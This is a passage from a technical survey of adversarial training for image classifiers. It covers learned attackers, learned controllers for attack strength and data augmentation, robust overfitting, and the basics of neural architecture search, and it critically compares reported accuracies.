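With this attacker, a second step made the classifier less robust and lowered its clean accuracy by 10 points. Jiang and colleagues report that training with the smaller attacker was unstable, and suspect that the compression loses information. The gradient version's accuracy was also 10 points lower under C&W than under PGD, a gap similar to the one that revealed GAIRAT's weakness. With the larger attacker, accuracy was slightly higher under C&W than under PGD. Either training with the smaller attacker produces robustness specific to PGD, or the two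 experiments used C&W differently.

Jiang and colleagues also combined the gradient attacker with *adversarial interpolation training*, which perturbs each image using the internal features of a second image. They report 79.20% accuracy under 100 PGD steps and 73.46% under C&W. The first figure is higher than the 75.28% that was the best AutoAttack result on RobustBench in July 2026, which came from a much larger network. A WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone is very unlikely to be that robust, so gradient masking is the more plausible explanation.

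They checked their main models for the five warning signs of gradient masking and found none. They also argue that the final classifier is an ordinary network, because they discard the attacker after training. That rules out masking by an added component, but a network's own weights can also mask gradients, for example by making the logits very large.

### Adding memory and randomness

A deterministic attacker always produces the same perturbation for a given image and classifier state, and the classifier may learn to resist only that one. *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced L2LDA, a method whose generator also takes random noise as input and refines its perturbation over several rounds. In the published code, the generator runs for ten rounds, and an extra training term with an adjustable weight rewards diverse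 perturbations.

Jang and colleagues reported better robustness than with earlier generators, under attacks with and without access to the model. According to the notes to their code, they decided when to stop training based on test-set performance. This inflates the reported results, because it selects the version of the model that happens to do best on the test images.

When Xiong and Hsieh ran L2LDA with its recommended settings, it did worse than plain PGD training. Its lowest accuracy under any attack was 34.27% on a VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) and 44.19% on a WideResNet, compared with 40.75% and 45.13% for PGD training. The settings may not have suited these networks, since the CIFAR-10 example in L2LDA's code uses a much smaller ResNet-20. As an attack, L2LDA's generator was weaker than ten-step PGD on every robustly trained model in the comparison, so its poor results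 are consistent with the idea that weaker attackers produce less robust models. Each pass through the data took L2LDA 1,972 seconds on the VGG-16, about 16 times as long as PGD training.

### A recurrent attacker with 120 parameters

Xiong and Hsieh thought that convolutional attackers had too many parameters to train easily and could not make good use of earlier steps. They instead used the earlier design of Andrychowicz and colleagues' learned optimizer, in which one small recurrent network handles every coordinate separately. In their attacker, each coordinate is a pixel value instead of a weight.

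For each pixel value, the network keeps a memory $h_t$ of ten numbers. It combines the memory with the current gradient $g_t$ and outputs a change $\delta_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(U g_t + W h_t), \qquad \delta_t = \tanh(V h_{t+1}), \qquad x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon(x'_t + \delta_t)$$

(The paper computes $\delta_t$ from $h_t$ instead of $h_{t+1}$. Taken literally, this would waste the first step, because the memory starts at zero.) $U$ and $V$ have 10 parameters each and $W$ has 10 × 10 = 100, for a total of 120. L2LDA's generator has 500,944, more than 4,000 times as many.

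The $\tanh$ keeps each change between −1 and 1. The maximum size of 1 is about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the attacker can reach the budget's limit in one step or take much smaller steps. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the same as in PGD.

Xiong and Hsieh removed the network's bias terms, the constants normally added before each $\tanh$. At a maximum of the loss the gradient is zero and the attack should stop, but a bias of 0.01 in the output would keep moving every pixel value by about 0.01 per step. Three steps would use up nearly the whole budget of 0.031, unless the gradient counteracted the bias. In principle the network could learn to set its biases to zero, but Xiong and Hsieh considered this unlikely in attacks of only ten steps. Removing the biases also makes the rule symmetric, so reversing the sign of every gradient reverses every change.

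One iteration of training goes as follows:

1. Add a tiny amount of random noise to each image in the batch and set the attacker's memory to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Run the recurrent network on each gradient, add the resulting changes to the image and project it back inside the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps, and record the loss after each one.
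5. Update the attacker to raise a weighted sum of the ten losses.
6. Update the classifier to lower its loss on the final perturbed images.

The weighted sum is the attacker's meta-objective:

$$M(\phi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, L(\theta, x'_t(\phi), y), \qquad w_t = t$$

The classifier trains only on the images from the last step, but Xiong and Hsieh found that including the losses from earlier steps worked better than counting only the last one, because the attacker then learned to raise the loss quickly. The weights grow with each step, so later losses still count more. With ten steps the weights add up to 55, and the last five steps account for 73% of the total and the first for less than 2%. Equal weights would have given the first five steps half of the total and rewarded short-term gains more.

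The same attacker works with TRADES. It then receives the gradient of the TRADES penalty and learns to increase that penalty.

### How strong the recurrent attacker is

Xiong and Hsieh also used the trained attacker to test finished models. The accuracies that remained on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Model under attack | PGD, 10 steps (%) | Learned attacker, 10 steps (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
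| VGG-16, PGD training | 42.32 | 41.07 | 40.75 |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 48.83 | 48.38 | 48.30 |
| WideResNet, PGD training | 46.64 | 45.41 | 45.13 |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 54.28 | 53.00 | 52.68 |

Ten steps of the learned attacker achieved about 80% to 85% of what PGD gained by going from 10 steps to 100, depending on the row of the table. The attacker's lead over PGD was largest in the first few steps, as its meta-objective would suggest. It also kept working when run for more steps than it was trained on. On the first model in the table, 40 learned steps lowered accuracy to 40.70%, just below the accuracy after 100 PGD steps.

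A better search for the highest loss does not help if the loss is a poor guide to misclassification. C&W, which uses a different loss, lowered the accuracy of the VGG-16 trained with TRADES to 45.94%, much further than the learned attacker or PGD did. For that model, the choice of loss mattered more than the efficiency of the search. Tramèr and colleagues also broke defences mainly by finding better losses.

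### Whether the trained models are more robust

Before building the learned attacker, Xiong and Hsieh tested whether a stronger training attack would help. They trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using either PGD or a version of PGD that chooses each step size by *backtracking line search*. This search starts with a large step and halves it until the loss rises by at least a small amount that depends on the gradient. It gives a better attack, but the extra loss evaluation for each trial step makes it too slow for routine use.

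| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under PGD with line search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.33 | 86.09 |
| PGD with line search | 88.71 | 88.00 |

The line search raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points under PGD and by 1.9 under the stronger attack. It may have helped partly because the baseline was poor. In Xiong and Hsieh's main MNIST experiment, ordinary PGD training reached 94.89% under ten PGD steps, though the network and test conditions may have differed. Testing several constant step sizes in the baseline would have shown whether a better fixed step size was enough. As the paper describes it, the line search also uses the gradient itself rather than its sign, so the experiment may have changed two things at once.

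The main results, for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, were as follows. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks they tried.

| Training method | Clean (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | C&W (%) | Lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.28 | 45.13 | 46.64 | 45.13 |
| PGD training with learned attacker | 85.92 | 45.98 | 47.26 | 45.98 |
| TRADES | 85.89 | 52.68 | 53.68 | 52.68 |
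| TRADES with learned attacker | 84.21 | 55.68 | 54.11 | 54.11 |

The learned attacker improved the lowest accuracy by 0.85 points for PGD training and 1.43 for TRADES. The gains were 2.1 and 1.3 points on the VGG-16, and 1.2 and 0.3 on MNIST. They are small but consistent across datasets and networks.

For TRADES on the WideResNet, the gain was 3.0 points under PGD but only 0.4 under C&W. On the VGG-16, the gain was slightly larger under C&W than under PGD, which makes the WideResNet gap less worrying.

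The same model also lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the TRADES penalty from 1 to 5, clean accuracy fell by about one point for each point of robustness gained. A stronger attacker makes the penalty larger, which might have much the same effect as raising its weight. Running plain TRADES with a higher weight would have tested this explanation. The explanation cannot account for the VGG-16 results, where the learned attacker improved both clean and robust accuracy.

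Training time is a bigger problem for the comparison. On the VGG-16, one pass through the data took 269 seconds with the learned attacker and 122 with PGD. For TRADES, it took 444 seconds instead of 189. All the methods used ten attack steps, which fairly tests the claim that a learned attacker does better with equal steps. But PGD could run for more than 20 steps in the time the learned attacker takes to run ten, and Xiong and Hsieh did not include that baseline.

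The baselines were also well below what PGD training can achieve. Jia and colleagues reached 54.88% under 50 PGD steps, almost 10 points above Xiong and Hsieh's WideResNet baseline under 100. The difference in steps explains little of this gap, and the rest probably comes from ordinary settings such as weight decay and the stopping rule. A gain of about one point might disappear with better settings.

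Xiong and Hsieh ran each method five times and reported the lowest accuracy, but not the spread between runs. Their strongest standard attacks were 100-step PGD and C&W, and they did not use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same year. Models trained with the learned attacker held up slightly better than the corresponding baselines against adversarial examples transferred from other networks. This is some evidence against gradient masking, but much weaker than an AutoAttack result would be.

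### Whether stronger attacks keep helping

Strengthening a very weak training attack makes a large difference, as Mądry and colleagues found when they replaced FGSM with PGD. Pang and colleagues found that stopping the training attack early had a smaller effect in their experiments.

Training with a stronger attack than ten-step PGD may add little robustness. Against the model that Jia and colleagues trained with plain PGD, ten PGD steps broke about 29 of every 100 test images, and AutoAttack broke only about 4 more. The model was mainly vulnerable to perturbations that PGD already finds. A better training attack could still help by finding higher losses on those 29 images, and training images may behave differently from test images. But these figures suggest that the quality of the attack's search is no longer the main limit on robustness, whereas extra data and larger networks have raised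 robustness by several points.

Training against a stronger attack can also harm a network, as it did with the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD. This is one reason later methods, such as the strategy network of Jia and colleagues, adjust the attack's strength instead of always maximizing it.

In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) point out that most defences protect against only one type of perturbation, such as one with a limit on the change to each pixel, and that training against several types at once takes much more compute. They meta-train a noise generator to make the classifier robust against several types of attack, whereas Xiong and Hsieh's attacker is trained only to raise the classifier's loss.

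### Learned attackers as tests

A learned attacker can also test finished models, but it then has to break defences that were not part of its meta-training. We can no longer assume that the problems are similar, because defences differ in their weights, architectures and training methods. A rule that works well on one defence may exploit features that others lack.

Yang and colleagues built their Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack, or MAMA, for this purpose. Like Xiong and Hsieh's attacker, it is a recurrent network that outputs an update direction at each step of the attack, but they meta-trained it on a range of images and defences. They split the defences into two groups. They first train the attacker on the *meta-train* group, then use the *meta-test* group to check whether what it learned carries over to other defences. They use both results to update the attacker.

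Suppose one version of an attacker breaks 60 of 100 images on the meta-train defences but only 45 on the meta-test defences, while another breaks 57 and 55. Meta-training on the meta-train defences alone would favour the first version, but counting both groups favours the second, which is more likely to work on a new defence.

All 12 defences that Yang and colleagues studied had lower accuracy under MAMA than under AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* describes a different approach, which keeps the hand-designed attacks and automates only how they are combined. It builds a new ensemble from AutoAttack's four attacks.

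A stronger attack is more clearly useful in testing than in training, because each additional adversarial example it finds tightens the estimate of the model's robustness, even if training against that attack would not make the model more robust.

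## Controllers for attack strength, data augmentation and other settings

Stronger training attacks don't always produce more robust models, so attack strength is worth tuning, and the best value may change during training. A *controller* keeps PGD as the attack and chooses its settings, or chooses other training settings, such as how to augment the images.

### Schedules that move from weak to strong attacks

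A strong attack early in training can keep a network from learning much, as with the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD. Researchers therefore hand-designed schedules that start with weak attacks, and Jia and colleagues describe three. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) raises the attack's strength in stages. Dynamic adversarial training (DART) measures how close the attack has come to converging and requires it to come closer as training proceeds. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops the attack early and trains on the mildest perturbations that still fool the classifier.

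Jia and colleagues list earlier results for all three on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10:

| Training attack | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| CAT | 77.4 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| DART | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| FAT | 88.0 | 49.9 | 48.7 |

DART and FAT gain 3 to 4 points under PGD. But Jia and colleagues trained the same architecture with a fixed PGD attack, stopped at the right time, and reached 55.1% accuracy under the same number of PGD steps. Under AutoAttack, their model's accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 47.5% for FAT. The stopping time appears to have mattered more than any of these schedules.

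### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely makes a network worse on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training is different. Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images continues to rise. They called this *robust overfitting* and found it on every dataset they tried:

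| Dataset and budget | Highest robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The simplest remedy for this overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the version of the model from when robust accuracy peaked. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with the 56.6% that the TRADES paper had reported for its own method under the same attack. TRADES overfits too. When Rice and colleagues ran its code to the end of a standard schedule, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

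Choosing the peak using test images inflates the score, but only slightly here. A smaller network scored 53.3% when Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point on the test set, and 53.1% when they chose it on 1,000 images held out from the training set.

Most other remedies helped less than early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting and lowered peak robust accuracy. Without early stopping, weight decay, a similar penalty on the weights and two kinds of augmentation each gave a final robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2% at their best settings. Larger networks had higher peaks but still lost robustness afterwards. Only a large set of additional images, combined with early stopping, clearly beat early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that the best model came at the end of training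 with 20 million generated images, but before pass 90 of 400 without them.

A controller can therefore raise the final robust accuracy just by delaying overfitting. Showing that it does more requires comparing it with a baseline that uses early stopping.

### How the strategy network works

LAS-AT, by Jia and colleagues, replaces the hand-made schedule with one learned by a strategy network. This network is a ResNet-18 that takes a training image and outputs a probability for each possible value of three settings: a budget from 3/255 to 15/255, a step size from 1/255 to 6/255, and 3 to 15 attack steps. If the numerators and step counts are whole numbers, there are 1,014 combinations. The trainer draws one combination $a$ for each image, runs PGD with it to get a perturbed image $x_a$, and updates the classifier on $x_a$.

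The reward has three terms:

$$R(a) = L(\theta, x_a, y) - 2\,L(\theta', x_{\text{ref}}, y) - 4\,L(\theta', x, y), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_a, y)$$

The first term is the classifier's loss on the perturbed image, so it rewards strong attacks. With this term alone, the strategy network would have little reason to avoid the largest budget. The other two terms are computed after one trial update on that image, which gives the classifier new weights $\theta'$. One subtracts the updated classifier's loss under a reference attack (ten PGD steps of 2/255 within 8/255), and the other subtracts its loss on the clean image. These terms penalize attacks that make the classifier worse at resisting the reference attack or classifying clean images.

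The strategy network's parameters $\phi$ affect the reward through the probabilities. For one image, the expected reward is

$$J(\phi) = \sum_a p_\phi(a \mid x)\, R(a)$$

The reward of a given combination is a fixed number, so only the probabilities have a gradient. Because $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, one can replace $\nabla p$ with $p \, \nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_a R(a)\, \nabla_\phi\, p_\phi(a \mid x) = \sum_a p_\phi(a \mid x)\, R(a)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(a \mid x)$$

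The last expression is an average over combinations drawn with probability $p_\phi$, so the trainer can estimate it by drawing one combination for each image in a batch and averaging $R(a)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(a \mid x)$. This is the REINFORCE update, which does not require the derivative of the attack.

Suppose there are only two options, a weak attack with a reward of 0.8 and a strong attack with a reward of 1.6, and a softmax over two logits gives each a probability of 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the strong attack's logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the strong attack and −0.5 for the weak attack. Drawing the strong attack therefore gives a gradient of 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 on that logit, and drawing the weak attack gives 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. Both draws are equally likely, so the average gradient is 0.2. The average gradient on the weak attack's logit is −0.2, so one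 step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of the strong attack from 50% to about 60%.

A single draw is noisy because it gives either 0.8 or −0.4 instead of 0.2. Subtracting the average reward of 1.2 from each reward would remove the noise in this example, because both draws would then give 0.2. The update that Jia and colleagues describe does not include this subtraction.

During training on CIFAR-10, the strategy network at first chose budgets across the whole range and later chose mostly large ones. Jia and colleagues interpret this as a learned progression from easy to difficult attacks. But a similar pattern could appear even if strong attacks were best from the start, because an untrained strategy network spreads its choices widely and narrows them as it learns.

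### Do the added rewards help?

To test the two added terms, Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each combination:

| Reward | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack strength only | 81.83 | 49.06 |
| With robustness after the update | 81.54 | 49.34 |
| With clean accuracy after the update | 81.90 | 49.20 |
| With both | 82.30 | 49.89 |

The two terms together add 0.83 points under AutoAttack, but separately they add only 0.28 and 0.14. These differences between single models are small, given the standard error of about 0.5 points for one test. Testing the models on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that standard error implies, but repeated training runs would have made it more convincing.

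Jia and colleagues also give a convergence theorem. After $T$ rounds of training, the average squared gradient with respect to the classifier's weights is at most

$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L_0}{T}} + \frac{5\kappa C^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in the gradient, $\Delta$ is the gap between the objective's starting value and its minimum, $L_0$ measures how quickly the objective's gradient can change, and $C$ measures how much the strategy network affects the classifier's gradient. The first term shrinks as training goes on, but the second does not because it depends on $\kappa$, the error of the attack.

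The constant $\mu$ comes from the assumption that the objective is *strongly concave* in the strategy network's parameters, which means that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This fails even with two options, because adding 1 to both logits leaves both probabilities unchanged, so the expected reward is flat in that direction. A ResNet-18 is much further from meeting the assumption. The theorem also concerns the gradient of all three reward terms together, although the classifier's updates use only the first. A small gradient means that training has settled, but the classifier may still not be robust.

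### How much the strategy network gains

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Jia and colleagues added the strategy network to three training methods. One is *adversarial weight perturbation* (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training, so that training favors weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. AutoAttack accuracy rose in all nine comparisons:

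| Base method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.69 → 53.58 | 27.86 → 29.03 | 13.78 → 16.74 |
| TRADES | 53.40 → 54.15 | 25.94 → 28.12 | 12.32 → 14.08 |
| AWP | 53.90 → 55.52 | 28.86 → 30.77 | 17.34 → 18.42 |

The experiments used a WideResNet-34-10 on the first two datasets and a smaller network on the third. Clean accuracy also rose in eight of the nine cases, so the strategy network did not simply trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. The PGD baseline used early stopping, which makes these gains more credible than those of the hand-made schedules. On a much larger WideResNet-70-16, the combination with AWP was only 0.4 points ahead of the best earlier model trained without additional data.

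The strategy network made training a ResNet-18 take 40% longer, but choosing how often to update the network took far more time. Jia and colleagues tried five update frequencies, and those runs took 2,926 minutes in total, as long as 11 runs of plain PGD training. They kept the frequency with the highest robust accuracy on test images, 54.29% under ten PGD steps compared with 53.15% for the baseline. Accuracy averaged 53.85% over the five runs and showed no clear trend across frequencies, so part of the 1.1-point gain may be luck.

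### Choosing each step of the attack

The strategy network sets one step size for the whole attack, whereas the controller in *A²* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) can change the attack at every step. It chooses from seven moves: a gradient step with or without taking the sign, either of these with momentum, two kinds of random noise, and no move at all. It also sets the step size as a weighted average of five values. Ten steps with seven moves each allow about 280 million sequences, including PGD and attacks that stop early.

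The controller scores each move by comparing the image's current gradient with a learned vector for that move. It then picks a move at random using *Gumbel-softmax*, which keeps the choice differentiable. This method adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a small number and applies a softmax. If two moves have equal scores and receive noise of 0.9 and 0.1, dividing by 0.1 gives 9 and 1, and the softmax puts 99.97% of the weight on the first. This is almost a choice of a single move, but the weight still varies smoothly with the scores, so the gradient of the classifier's loss can train the controller directly, without REINFORCE. The controller is trained only to raise that loss, as is Xiong and Hsieh's learned attacker.

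Ten steps of A² were about as strong an attack as 20 steps of PGD. On one robust WideResNet, accuracy was 60.22% under 10 steps of PGD, 59.67% under 10 steps of A² and 59.64% under 20 steps of PGD. Running 10 steps of A² took only 7% longer than running 10 steps of PGD.

Training a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with A² raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.08% to 55.03% for TRADES and from 54.04% to 54.86% for AWP. With AWP, each pass through the data took 970 seconds instead of 920. For plain PGD training, Xu, Zhu and colleagues report a rise from 47.04% to 48.36%, but Jia and colleagues reached 51.69% with early stopping. The 47.04% baseline is also doubtful, because Jiang and colleagues list the same figure, with the same clean accuracy, as a result under 20 PGD steps. The AutoAttack figure may therefore be a copying error.

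A stronger attack did not prevent robust overfitting. On SVHN with a smaller network, A² raised the highest robust accuracy under PGD from 53.36% to 56.76%, but this accuracy fell to 44.75% by the end of training, almost the same as the 44.49% of plain PGD training.

### Learned data augmentation

Data augmentation addresses overfitting more directly by giving the network more varied images. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023) trains a controller that picks, for each image, a flip, a crop, a change of colour or shape, and a patch to erase. The classifier then trains on a PGD attack against the augmented image $\hat{x}$.

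The controller's reward measures how hard the augmented image is:

$$R = \big[L(\theta, \hat{x}', y) - L(\theta, \hat{x}, y)\big] - \lambda \big[L(\theta_0, \hat{x}, y) - L(\theta_0, x, y)\big]$$

Here $\hat{x}'$ is the augmented image after the attack, and $\theta_0$ are the weights of a fixed network that Li and colleagues trained on clean images without augmentation. The first bracket measures the damage done by the attack, and the second measures how far the augmentation has moved the image away from normal ones. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, a rotation with 1.5 in the first bracket and 2 in the second scores 0.9 overall. A drastic colour change with 1.7 and 4 scores only 0.5, even though it makes the image more vulnerable.

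The controller learns with REINFORCE. It draws several augmentations for each image and subtracts their average reward from each reward to reduce noise. A further penalty keeps the probability of each option from getting too high or too low. Without it, robust accuracy on a PreActResNet-18 collapsed from 50.57% to 22.47%, because the controller settled on a few augmentations and stopped sampling the others. In the two-option example, the average gradient on the strong attack's logit drops from 0.2 to 0.008 if the attack's probability falls to 1%, so a good option that did poorly early on may never recover.

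On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, Li and colleagues compared AROID with fixed kinds of augmentation:

| Augmentation | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop and flip | 85.83 | 52.26 |
| TrivialAugment (random choices from a menu) | 87.35 | 53.86 |
| AutoAugment (found by a search for ordinary training) | 87.71 | 54.60 |
| IDBH (found by a search for adversarial training) | 88.61 | 55.29 |
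| AROID | 88.99 | 55.91 |

AROID also did best under AutoAttack on the four other combinations of network and dataset in this comparison. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it raised robust accuracy from 36.2% to 40.4%.

AROID's main advantage over IDBH is that its search takes far less compute. IDBH needs a complete run of adversarial training for every candidate, and its search on a PreActResNet-18 took 413 GPU-hours. AROID needed 9.5 GPU-hours and reached almost the same robust accuracy (50.57%, against 50.47% for IDBH). A version that updates the controller less often took 6.2 hours and reached 50.52%. The AROID times leave out the grid search that Li and colleagues used for its own settings. They say that usually only $\lambda$ needs retuning for a new network or dataset.

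### Fixed rules and ordinary tuning

Some automatic methods choose settings with fixed rules instead of learning them. *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) does this for *robust fine-tuning*, which adapts a robust network trained on ImageNet to a new dataset. The best earlier method, TWINS, needed a grid search for each new dataset. AutoLoRa adapts AutoAttack's step-size rule to set the learning rate. At set checkpoints, it halves the rate if robust accuracy on held-out images has stopped improving. Another rule shifts weight in the loss from clean to attacked images as clean training accuracy rises.

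AutoLoRa also adds a small set of extra weights to the network, which learn from the clean images. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli added them because they found that the gradients for clean and attacked images often point in very different directions. The main network learns from the attacked images and from the extra weights' outputs. The extra weights add less than 5% to the number of parameters, and AutoLoRa discards them after training.

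Across six datasets, AutoLoRa's AutoAttack accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher than that of TWINS on a ResNet-18 and 0.3 to 3.0 points higher on a ResNet-50. The learning-rate rule does not seem to be the reason. When Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli added it to TWINS, robust accuracy under PGD fell by 0.04 to 1.31 points on each of the four datasets they tried. The rule roughly matched a tuned learning rate without needing to be tuned, but the gains in robustness must come from the extra weights, the changing loss weights or both.

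Ordinary hyperparameter search chooses all the settings before each run starts. Mendes and colleagues searched nine settings and compared tuning the standard and adversarial phases separately with using the same settings for both. The best separate settings reduced the adversarial error by only 5% on average and the clean error by 9%, relative to the best shared settings. The large gains they reported from separate tuning were best cases. Separate tuning also increased the number of possible configurations from 320 to 2,560.

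Weak attacks can reduce the computation such a search needs. Mendes and colleagues trained models with the same settings against attacks of different strengths and compared the errors. Results with five or ten PGD steps almost always had a correlation above 80% with results for 20 steps, and usually above 90%. For FGSM, the correlation was as low as 53%, especially with large perturbation budgets, where models trained with FGSM can suddenly lose all resistance to PGD. Their search method chooses the number of PGD steps and passes through the data for each trial. In the best case, it found equally good settings 2.1 times as fast as the same method with a fixed number of PGD steps, and 5.4 times as fast as a standard method that always runs full trials. But they trained for at most 16 passes and did not use AutoAttack, so the selected settings may not be the best for a full-length run.

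### Would a tuned fixed setting do as well?

The five methods differ in what they choose, how they learn and what they cost:

| Method | What it chooses | Signal | Cost | AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy network, Jia and colleagues | Budget, step size and number of steps for each image | REINFORCE with three rewards | 40% more training time | 51.69% → 53.58% with PGD training |
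| A², Xu, Zhu and colleagues | Move and step size at each attack step | Gradient of the classifier's loss | 5% more training time with AWP | 54.04% → 54.86% with AWP |
| AROID, Li and colleagues | Augmentation of each image | REINFORCE with a reward for hard images | Up to 44% more computation | 52.26% → 55.91% with PGD training |
| AutoLoRa, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli | Learning rate and loss weights | Fixed rules based on accuracy | No grid search; under 5% more parameters | 47.89% → 48.95% against TWINS, ResNet-18 |
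| Hyperparameter search, Mendes and colleagues | Nine fixed settings | Clean and adversarial error | One training run per full trial | Not reported |

A controller that makes training 40% longer adds less compute than one extra training run, and one extra run doesn't allow much tuning. But the controller adds this compute to every run, whereas a team can often reuse a tuned setting. Controllers also have settings of their own, and choosing those takes full training runs.

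The closest existing test for the strategy network is a random search that Jia and colleagues ran over the same ranges of attack settings. The random search did worse under every attack, but how much this shows depends on how many settings it tried. A more informative test would use the same compute as the 11 runs that went into choosing the update frequency to try plain PGD training with different fixed perturbation budgets. The strategy network often trains with budgets well above 8/255 and the baseline never does, so a fixed budget of 10/255 or 12/255 might produce some of the same gain.

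AROID was tested with better control experiments. Li and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 with augmentations drawn at random from AROID's menu. Robust accuracy was 49.18%, compared with 48.21% for random crops and 50.57% for AROID, so the menu alone accounts for about 40% of the gain. But the random augmentations lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points, while AROID raised it by 2.2. Li and colleagues also used similar extra compute to train larger networks with ordinary augmentation. The best of these reached 52.98% robust accuracy, about 3 points below AROID on the smaller WideResNet.

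Another experiment suggests that the controller doesn't need to adapt to each new network. Li and colleagues saved the controller after every pass through the data and replayed the saved versions while training a new classifier. On the same architecture and dataset, robust accuracy was 55.61%, 0.3 points lower than when the controller learned alongside the classifier. Replaying a controller from CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. A schedule learned once therefore keeps most of the benefit, and reusing it takes about as much compute as ordinary augmentation.

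Simple fixed methods can perform about as well as learned controllers. *Stochastic weight averaging* (SWA) averages a network's weights over the later part of training and adds very little computation. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, PGD training with SWA reached 54.29% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.58% for the strategy network, although the second figure appears to come from the original paper. Adding CutMix, a fixed augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, raised SWA's result to 56.03%, slightly above AROID alone. AROID with SWA reached 56.67%, a gain of 0.6 points over CutMix with SWA, whereas AROID gained 3.7 points over random crops.

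Li and colleagues note that in ordinary training, a simple grid search or even random choices can match elaborate learned augmentation. They leave open whether this is also true of adversarial training. The amount of training data may matter more than how the augmentation is chosen. AROID raised robust accuracy from 57.95% to 61.49% with 500,000 additional photographs, but only from 63.39% to 63.56% with 50 million generated images, because the generated images had already removed most of the robust overfitting that augmentation is meant to reduce.

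## How neural architecture search works

None of the controllers described so far changes the network's architecture, which is chosen before adversarial training begins. *Neural architecture search* (NAS) automates that choice. Researchers developed most NAS methods for ordinary training, so the results below are for clean accuracy.

The task has the same two levels as other learned choices, with an architecture $a$ in place of the parameters $\phi$:

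$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(a), a\big), \qquad \theta^*(a) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta, a)$$

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides every method into three parts. The *search space* $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of architectures the method can choose from. The *search strategy* determines which architecture to try next. *Performance estimation* scores each one, most simply by training it fully and measuring its accuracy on validation images.

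In a later survey, also called *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2023) noted that this scheme doesn't fit *one-shot* methods. These methods train a single large network that contains every candidate, so the strategy can't be separated from the estimation. White and colleagues therefore sort most strategies into one-shot methods and *black-box* methods, which need only a score for each architecture.

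### The search space

Some early searches designed a whole network layer by layer. Most later ones design only a *cell*, a small block that the network repeats many times, as in hand-designed networks such as ResNet. A cell has far fewer parts than a network, and a cell found on small images can be stacked more times for large ones. Elsken and colleagues report that one group estimated that searching for cells made its search seven times as fast, and that the group's cells transferred from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. But people still have to decide how many cells to use and how to connect them.

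Popular cell spaces contain as many as $10^{18}$ or $10^{35}$ architectures. Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built one small enough to train every member. Its cell has four nodes, numbered 0 to 3. Node 0 receives the cell's input and node 3 gives its output. An edge runs from each node to every later one, which makes six edges, and each edge carries one of five operations:

- *zeroize*, which removes the connection;
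- a *skip connection*, which passes the values on unchanged;
- a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position in the image;
- a 3 × 3 convolution, which also mixes neighbouring positions;
- 3 × 3 average pooling, which averages each position with its neighbours.

Each node sums its inputs. The full network stacks 15 copies of the cell in three groups of five, with fixed blocks between the groups. The copies have the same structure, but each learns its own weights.

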